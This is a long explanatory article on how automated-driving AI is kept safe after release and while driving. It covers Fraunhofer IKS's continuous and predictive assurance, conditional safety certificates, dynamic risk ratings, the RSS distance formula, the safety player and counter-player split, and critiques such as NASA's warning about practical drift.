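An argument that is good at release can still become outdated. For example, Reinhard Stolle, deputy director of Fraunhofer IKS, told Hengl in *Bringing the best technology safely into the vehicle* that a car has to recognise people on scooters even if scooters were uncommon when engineers developed it.

The clause on operation in ISO/PAS 8800 covers field data collection, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and retraining followed by new validation and approval. Continuous assurance means doing this throughout the car's life, so that the safety case stays up to date as the roads and the software change.

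The work depends on safety performance indicators (SPIs), which show whether the claims in the safety case still hold. A car can't directly check, for example, Hawkins's claim that the network detects stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames, because nobody labels the images that customers' cars record. It could instead count how often it passes a mapped stop sign that the network failed to detect in time. This SPI would be imperfect, since a missing detection could also mean that the map is out of date.

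Suppose the SPI gets worse in one region every autumn. Engineers would search the stored images for the root cause, which might be low sun behind the signs. They could then exclude those conditions from the ODD until they had added suitable training data, retrained the network and tested it again. Finally, they would revise the safety case, including the assumption that the training data covered the lighting conditions.

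Fraunhofer IKS sells help with all of these steps. In *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions*, it offers monitors that software generates from a formal version of the safety argument, so that each assumption about uncertainty is checked in the field. In *AI Act and High-Risk Systems*, it advertises training on ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 and lists its lead on ISO/PAS 8800 as a reference. The institute therefore earns money from the need it describes, although ISO's own clause on operation supports the need.

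The Dagstuhl participants noted that safety cases are difficult to update automatically because they have no standard form. One manufacturer may write long documents while another draws diagrams, and software cannot find the claim that a new measurement affects unless somebody has marked the connection. Fraunhofer IKS uses Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical language that links claims to the evidence for them. The notation standardises the symbols, but engineers still have to decide what the argument must contain and how much evidence is enough.

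### Collecting evidence for the next release

Time is another difficulty. A slide in Trapp's 2025 talk gives the "Cycle-Time Automotive" as 10 to 14 days, presumably the interval between software releases, since the next slides deal with faster safety engineering. For each release, engineers have to work out what the changes affect and restore any part of the safety case that no longer holds.

A fleet cannot collect much evidence about rare events in two weeks. If 10,000 cars each drove 40 kilometres a day, they would cover 5.6 million kilometres in 14 days. If no failure occurred, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that failures happen less than once in about 1.9 million kilometres. Human drivers in Germany or the United States average more than 100 million kilometres between fatal accidents.

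Trapp's answer is "predictive assurance", in which engineers start gathering evidence before the new release exists as a product. They draft the safety case for the future release and identify the missing evidence. They put a data collector into the current release and run it in shadow mode, where it processes real sensor data but cannot control the car. The results go into the next safety case as statistical evidence. Because shadow mode does not affect the driving, cars with human drivers can take part too, and a million of them would cover 560 million kilometres in the same two weeks.

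The method works best for collecting facts about the world. If the fleet records how often branches hide stop signs, the result stays useful when engineers replace the detector. Statistics about the detector itself describe the version that produced them, so engineers who fix a fault after the shadow run must show that the earlier results still apply or collect new ones.

Shadow mode also cannot show what would have happened if the new software had been driving. If the car had braked earlier, for example, the driver behind would have reacted differently and the cameras would have recorded a different scene. Engineers can use simulation and test drives to investigate this, but these add uncertainty and take time.

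### An assistant for the safety engineers

Trapp wants AI to speed up the human part of the process as well. He told Hengl, in *We combine the strengths of GPT with those of established safety tools*, that growing complexity and shorter development cycles make it almost impossible to check a system's safety by hand. His institute is developing the Safety Companion, an assistant based on large language models. When engineers update a system, the assistant can identify what the change affects and what evidence they need to provide, and it can sometimes suggest solutions.

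Trapp acknowledges that language models give inconsistent and sometimes false answers, and so could create more work for safety engineers than they save. The Companion therefore draws on the company's own documents and runs established analysis tools and simulations. Florian Geissler, who works on it at the institute, said that the agent decides which tasks go to the language model and passes critical subtasks to conventional functions. Neither he nor Trapp gave Hengl figures on how often the Companion overlooks a hazard or an affected requirement, though those figures would matter most for this use.

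Trapp insists that a person stay in control and remain responsible for the system's safety. But in his 2025 slides he asked his audience whether they would admit to "merely clicking 'approved' without truly reading the output", which is a good objection to relying on human oversight. His group wants to use brain-computer interfaces to measure the attention and workload of people who work with AI, because he does not trust surveys about this. If engineers have to approve a revised safety analysis every two weeks, their attention may become the weakest part of the process.

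### What the law already requires

Some monitoring after release is a legal duty in 2026, at least where UN and EU vehicle rules apply. In *Safety as a commitment to people*, Moritz Schneider, a functional safety expert at BMW who takes part in WG 14, told Hengl that UN Regulations 157 and 171 require manufacturers to have a safety management system. Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents in the field and report critical ones to the approval authority. Regulation 171 requires monitoring and reporting for driver assistance, and Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 requires in-service reporting for fully automated vehicles.

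These rules are less demanding than continuous assurance as Fraunhofer IKS describes it. They require manufacturers to look for dangerous events and deal with them, but they do not prescribe SPIs for each claim in a safety case or a shadow-mode collector for the next release. Regulation 156, on software updates, may slow Trapp's cycle, because if an update affects a property that the authority has approved, the manufacturer may need an extension of the approval before sending the update to customers' cars.

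The EU's AI Act requires less of road vehicles than the institute's marketing suggests. Fraunhofer IKS gives AI for autonomous vehicles as an example of a high-risk system that needs a conformity assessment before launch. But Article 2 exempts vehicles under EU type approval from most of the Act's duties, including the duty of providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

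## How would safety be checked while the car is driving?

A car that drives into fog must rely on the software it already has, because field data and updates improve only the next release. Trapp wants that software to contain enough of the engineers' safety analysis for the car to adapt within limits those engineers have approved. He first worked on this for farm machinery, where the problem arises whenever a farmer connects two machines that nobody has assessed together.

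### Certificates with conditions

A baler from one manufacturer can control the speed of a tractor from another. Manufacturers cannot test every pairing, so Trapp and his colleagues in Kaiserslautern developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, which he describes in his 2015 thesis. A ConSert lists the guarantees a machine can give and the demands other machines must meet first, each with an integrity level. Safety experts check every variant and issue the ConSert at design time.

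For example, the tractor might require the acceleration command it receives to stay within 0.5 m/s² of the intended value. When the farmer connects the baler, the tractor checks this requirement against the baler's guarantees and opens its acceleration interface only if they match. The check is possible because both machines use the same vocabulary for their services and possible failures. Manufacturers can base this vocabulary on the ISOBUS standard for farm machinery.

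Some properties depend on both machines together. For example, if two sensors back each other up, the connected machines have to check that the two signals do not depend on the same device. Trapp calls such checks runtime evidences.

In *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020) applied ConSerts to a pair of trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the leading truck, and the follower controls its own speed. The gap must never fall below the safe distance, a goal the researchers rate ASIL D. The safe distance depends on the brakes and load of both trucks, the road surface and the quality of the radio link. If the trucks can check these conditions while driving, they don't always have to keep the gap that the worst combination would require.

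### Three depths of awareness

In 2018 Trapp and colleagues applied the idea to a single car and called it dynamic safety management. The car monitors itself and its surroundings, evaluates safety models while driving, and adapts accordingly. These models are machine-readable versions of the engineers' analyses.

In *Understanding Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022), the third of his Fraunhofer blog posts on resilience, Trapp insists on separating the components that drive the car from the adaptation manager that reconfigures them. If programmers scatter adaptation rules through the code, nobody can list the configurations that may arise. Twenty components with four modes each allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. For safety-relevant systems, Trapp usually limits the manager to modes and parameters that engineers have defined, under conditions they have also defined. Within those limits, the manager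 searches for the most useful configuration.

Trapp's 2023 post for Fraunhofer IKS compares such systems to an iceberg. The visible tip is the change, such as a switch to another sensor, and the analysis that justifies it lies below the surface, at the level of the architecture, the requirements or the risk. As the car's own analysis goes deeper, more responsibility moves from the engineers to the car.

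His example for the architecture level is a yaw-rate sensor, which measures how fast the car is turning. The sensor loses its calibration when the car drives into a cold, foggy valley. The car replaces it with an estimator, whose values are less accurate, so the components that use them may have to switch algorithms or change parameters too. To manage these changes, engineers write a contract for each configuration of each component. The contract specifies what the configuration needs and what it guarantees when those needs are met, and it can include conditions such as a dry road or a maximum speed. The car looks for a combination of configurations in which every contract holds, without changing the risk analysis or the safety concept.

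At the requirements level, the car also changes what it has to achieve. In Trapp's example, a driverless shuttle has to stop for close pedestrians only when it is moving faster than 5 km/h. When it starts from a standstill in a crowd, it follows a different safety concept, monitoring whether people are paying attention and creeping into gaps as they move aside, like a human driver. Once the car has selected its requirements, it searches for the components that best meet them, so engineers can add a new sensor without rewriting the requirements. A drawback of this flexibility is that judging a pedestrian's attention probably takes machine learning, the kind of component Trapp considers unsafe.

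A car with awareness at the risk level would decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. Trapp knows of no approach that does this, and he is glad about that.

### One hazard with two ratings

In slides from September 2025, Trapp uses the example of a cruise control that accelerates unintentionally. When the car is stopping at a pedestrian crossing in a city, he rates the event E4, C3 and S2, which gives ASIL C. On a highway the injuries could be worse (S3), but the driver can easily correct the error (C1), so the result is ASIL B. The stricter rating, ASIL C, applies to the safety goal, which is to avoid unintended acceleration of more than 2 m/s² for more than one second. An error right at that limit adds about 7 km/h to the speed and one metre to the distance travelled, and the extra metre matters much more at a crossing than on a highway.

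If the car can establish that it is on a highway, the crossing no longer needs to be considered and ASIL B is enough for the moment. A later slide adds rain and speed to the inputs and shows C2 and S1 next to ASIL A, the level the standard's table gives for those ratings at E4.

However, a car cannot simply lower an ASIL while driving, because engineers finish the work that the level demands before the manufacturer sells the car. Software developed to ASIL B does not become ASIL C software when the car crosses the city limits, and the cost of developing ASIL C software is the same wherever it runs.

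The car can change which components it uses and how it uses them. On the highway it could accept commands from a function developed only to ASIL B, keep driving after losing a backup, or tolerate a slightly larger error. In the city it would have to return to its ASIL C components or switch the cruise control off. The manufacturer saves the cost of ASIL C development only by leaving those components out, which restricts the cruise control's ODD to highways.

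The position and map data also become safety-critical. If an outdated map makes the car apply its highway rules at a pedestrian crossing, its protection is too weak for that location. Under ISO 26262's inheritance rule, the position and map functions would therefore need ASIL C, unless sufficiently independent sources shared the requirement. Trapp marks them "ASIL X" and leaves the level open.

In Trapp's slides, a fuzzy inference system takes probabilities for the possible situations and works with graded statements such as "probably a highway". Engineers then have to decide how much certainty is enough. If the car is 95% likely to be on a highway, there is still a 5% chance that it is somewhere else, such as at a crossing, and averaging the ratings for the two situations would hide the rating for the crossing.

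Other vehicles and the cloud could supply more information about the context. But developers have seldom used such data in safety-critical driving functions because it may be late, incomplete or unavailable, according to *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*.

Khastgir, Sandberg and Dhadyalla use a real-time ASIL differently in *Introducing ASIL inspired dynamic tactical safety decision framework for automated vehicles*. Their framework calculates an ASIL for a combined cruise control and emergency braking system, then restricts what the system may do to bring the value down. Because the ASIL here measures current risk, the framework doesn't imply that the rigour of finished software can vary with the road.

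### The criticism of RSS

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Intel and Mobileye published in 2017, is a set of rules for safe driving that includes a minimum distance to the car in front. Reich and colleagues give the formula, which in simpler notation is:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the follower's speed and u is the leader's. The follower may accelerate at rate a during its reaction time t and then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the leader brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

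Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the reaction time is half a second, a is 2 m/s² and B is 10 m/s². The required distance is about 25 metres if engineers can count on only 4 m/s² from the follower's brakes, and about 11 metres if they can count on 8 m/s².

The distance therefore changes with speed, but engineers fix the braking values in advance. Trapp objects that the values should differ between a dry road, heavy rain and snow. He calls RSS a more sophisticated version of the light barrier that safeguards a machine, and rejects the label "dynamic safety assurance" for it. Extensions such as risk-aware RSS adapt to the situation, but he complains that they often don't separate the safeguard from the logic that adjusts it.

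He does not reject the formula itself. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) suggest keeping RSS and adjusting its parameters during the drive. They note that human drivers break the RSS rules quite often in ordinary traffic, so a car that always obeys them may drive too cautiously.

### A safety player and a counter-player

Trapp's two braking distances, 24.1 and 9.6 metres, show how much a car might gain from knowing its situation better. His slides don't give the speed or the decelerations, so the values that fit these distances are a reconstruction.

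The same reconstruction shows the danger of overestimating how hard the car can brake. If a car at 50 km/h relies on a deceleration of 10 m/s² but a wet road allows only 5 m/s², it will still be travelling at 35 km/h at the point where it should have stopped.

To drive smoothly at shorter distances, the car also has to predict what other people will do, such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to cross. Trapp says this takes AI as well as data from other vehicles and the cloud, neither of which engineers could allow in the safety-critical path. In *Safety-Counter-Player*, Trapp, Herd and Frank (2025) therefore divide the work between two components. The safety player is the last line of defence and intervenes only when absolutely necessary. The counter-player makes the car as useful as possible and tries to keep the safety player from having to intervene. It can use AI and outside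 data because it is not part of the safety-critical path.

The safety player gives the counter-player an alertness value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no signal. Suppose the counter-player predicts that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb, and the car drives on. If she keeps walking, the alertness value rises and the counter-player slows the car gently. The safety player brakes hard only if this is not enough. A monitor that enforced a worst-case distance would brake much earlier, even if the pedestrian was going to wait.

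The older Simplex architecture also backs up a complex controller with a simple one. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), a monitor switches to the simpler controller when the system approaches an unsafe state or the learned component misbehaves. Tests on an inverted pendulum and a small rover with a camera and lidar showed that this could contain unsafe behaviour by the AI. Trapp's alertness value adds an earlier warning, so the complex controller can correct itself before the simple one takes over.

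Although the counter-player is outside the safety-critical path, its quality affects the risk. If it gets the car into a situation that requires the safety player once every 1,000 hours, and the safety player fails in one of 100,000 such situations, the protection fails once in 100 million hours. If such situations occur every ten hours instead, the protection fails a hundred times as often. Trapp therefore wants the counter-player to be highly reliable and to follow basic safety principles, but he does not require what he calls "religious" safety. Engineers can measure this part of the risk because interventions are far more common than accidents.

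The safety player's task remains difficult. It has to detect the pedestrian without relying on the counter-player's AI, and it can wait until the last moment to brake only if it can determine how much grip the road offers. Braking late and hard also gives the driver of the car behind less time to react.

### Who decides what is safe enough?

In the DATE conference session *Dynamic Risk Assessment in Autonomous Systems*, Peter Liggesmeyer, Rasmus Adler and Richard Hawkins pointed out that assessing risk at runtime implies moral decisions about which risks are acceptable. They asked whether algorithms should determine integrity levels at all.

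In 2023, Trapp left the judgment of risk to engineers: "we reason about risk and define rules that the system will follow". The car may establish that it is not in a certain situation and drop the safety goals that apply only there. It may also calculate how much acceleration to permit. Engineers have already judged that these rules keep the remaining risk acceptable. Trapp takes the same view of software that calculates collision probabilities, since people still have to decide whether a car that follows the calculation is safe enough. One of his 2025 slides is titled "Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA) @ Runtime", which suggests that the car would judge the risk itself, but the 2025 example is consistent with his earlier position as long as engineers set the rules for combining the ratings.

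With ConSerts, experts approve every guarantee and its conditions at design time, and the machines only check at runtime which conditions hold. Reich and colleagues describe ConSerts as "shifting the final safety certification step to runtime", but this step applies the experts' existing approval, even if nobody has seen that particular combination of machines before.

In his thesis, Trapp also described steps closer to real certification at runtime. A system could adapt its safety case, devise new tests after a change, repeat the safety analysis and finally identify new hazards and set its own safety goals. He expected the authorities to be less likely to accept each increase in flexibility, and called acceptance of a full hazard analysis at runtime "quite improbable". He thought even automated testing at runtime was far from practical use, because showing that the test tools give correct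 results can be harder than showing that the system is safe.

However, because approval happens in advance, runtime certificates can only handle "known unknowns", which the thesis defines as contexts that engineers anticipated without knowing which one would occur. Trapp's case against the standards starts from situations that nobody anticipated, so his runtime methods do more to reduce the drawbacks of worst-case design than to handle those situations.

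### Where the checks could fail

Every runtime rule depends on the car recognising its situation. Adler, who works at Fraunhofer IESE, acknowledged in SafeTRANS's *Assuring safety of autonomous systems* (2020) that it was still unclear how to certify that a system would always understand its situation well enough to manage all risks. A rule for wet roads, for example, is also of little use if engineers have not defined when a road counts as wet. The experts at the Dagstuhl seminar, whose discussions Troubitsyna and colleagues summarise, called the lack of specification and consistency in ODDs a critical issue.

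Engineers can reduce the danger by making the strictest rules the default and letting the car relax them only when it has good evidence. Then the car is in danger only if it wrongly detects a highway, because failing to detect one just reduces performance somewhat. But in complicated traffic the car may rarely have good enough evidence, in which case it still assumes the worst case most of the time.

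Engineers must also prove that the adaptation logic is correct, including the transitions. For instance, when the car replaces its yaw-rate sensor with an estimator, the steering must not combine the estimator's less accurate values with settings meant for the sensor, even briefly. A manager with a limited set of explicit modes is a reasonable candidate for mathematical proof. The Dagstuhl participants reported successful experiments in formally verifying decision-making and path-planning components, but thought it unlikely that anyone could formally model neural networks. Engineers may therefore be able to prove that the car follows the right rule for a dry road, but not that it recognises when the road is dry.

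In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), Denney and Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center object to trading safety margins for performance in particular situations. They warn that this can start "practical drift", in which a system gradually becomes riskier than the one the authorities approved. Their example is an aircraft that taxis autonomously. To get more aircraft through on a dry runway in clear weather, operators allow it to stray further from the centreline. When no accidents follow, they relax other safeguards as well, and the absence of accidents hides the growing risk. Denney and Pai hold that a safety case should always cover the worst credible effects.

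Trapp can reply that his engineers approve each relaxation beforehand, so it is part of the safety case. This is a good answer for a single release but a weaker one over many, because engineers who see no accidents may loosen the rules a little each time. Denney and Pai propose measuring how well each safeguard works in operation and recalculating the risk from the results, which would also be a sensible check on Trapp's rules.

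### Dynamic risk management and LOPAAS

Fraunhofer IESE, Trapp's former institute, calls its version dynamic risk management. It combines assessments of how dangerous the current situation is and what the car can still do safely. ConSerts can provide the second assessment. For the first, Schneider and colleagues describe SINADRA, a framework that Reich and Trapp introduced in 2020. SINADRA uses Bayesian networks to estimate the probability of a dangerous outcome from observations such as the weather, lighting, road layout and behaviour of other road users.

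Schneider and colleagues accept that some of the AI-based parts may not reach the integrity that safety standards require. A conventional last layer of defence is then responsible for safety, and the outer layers should work well enough that this last layer hardly ever has to act. Trapp's safety player and counter-player follow much the same principle, but the agreement is not independent support for his view, since he helped develop both lines of work.

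Fraunhofer IESE, Fraunhofer IKS and the University of York combined their research in LOPAAS (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems), which Fraunhofer IESE (2021) announced as a project to develop a reference safety architecture and a matching safety argument. IESE contributed dynamic risk management, IKS worked on AI that recognises situations and on monitoring its uncertainty, and York worked on the safety argument, according to Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023). The partners had robotaxis and highway pilots in mind. Driving Vision News' *Lopaas* (2024) reported in July that the project had developed its architecture.

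The practical evidence comes mainly from warehouses. In a project with Hitachi, IESE estimated from people's current tasks and earlier movements whether somebody was likely to step in front of a driverless vehicle. Adler said in 2023 that the method worked very well in these simple environments and that Hitachi planned to use it in its forklifts, but that the partners still had to optimise it for complex traffic. Fraunhofer gave no figures for accidents, near misses or unnecessary stops. Schneider and colleagues wrote in 2024 that work on the complete system was "still just at the beginning". A warehouse operator can also control who enters and how fast the vehicles drive, so success there is weak evidence that the method would work in open traffic, which is what Trapp's argument is about.
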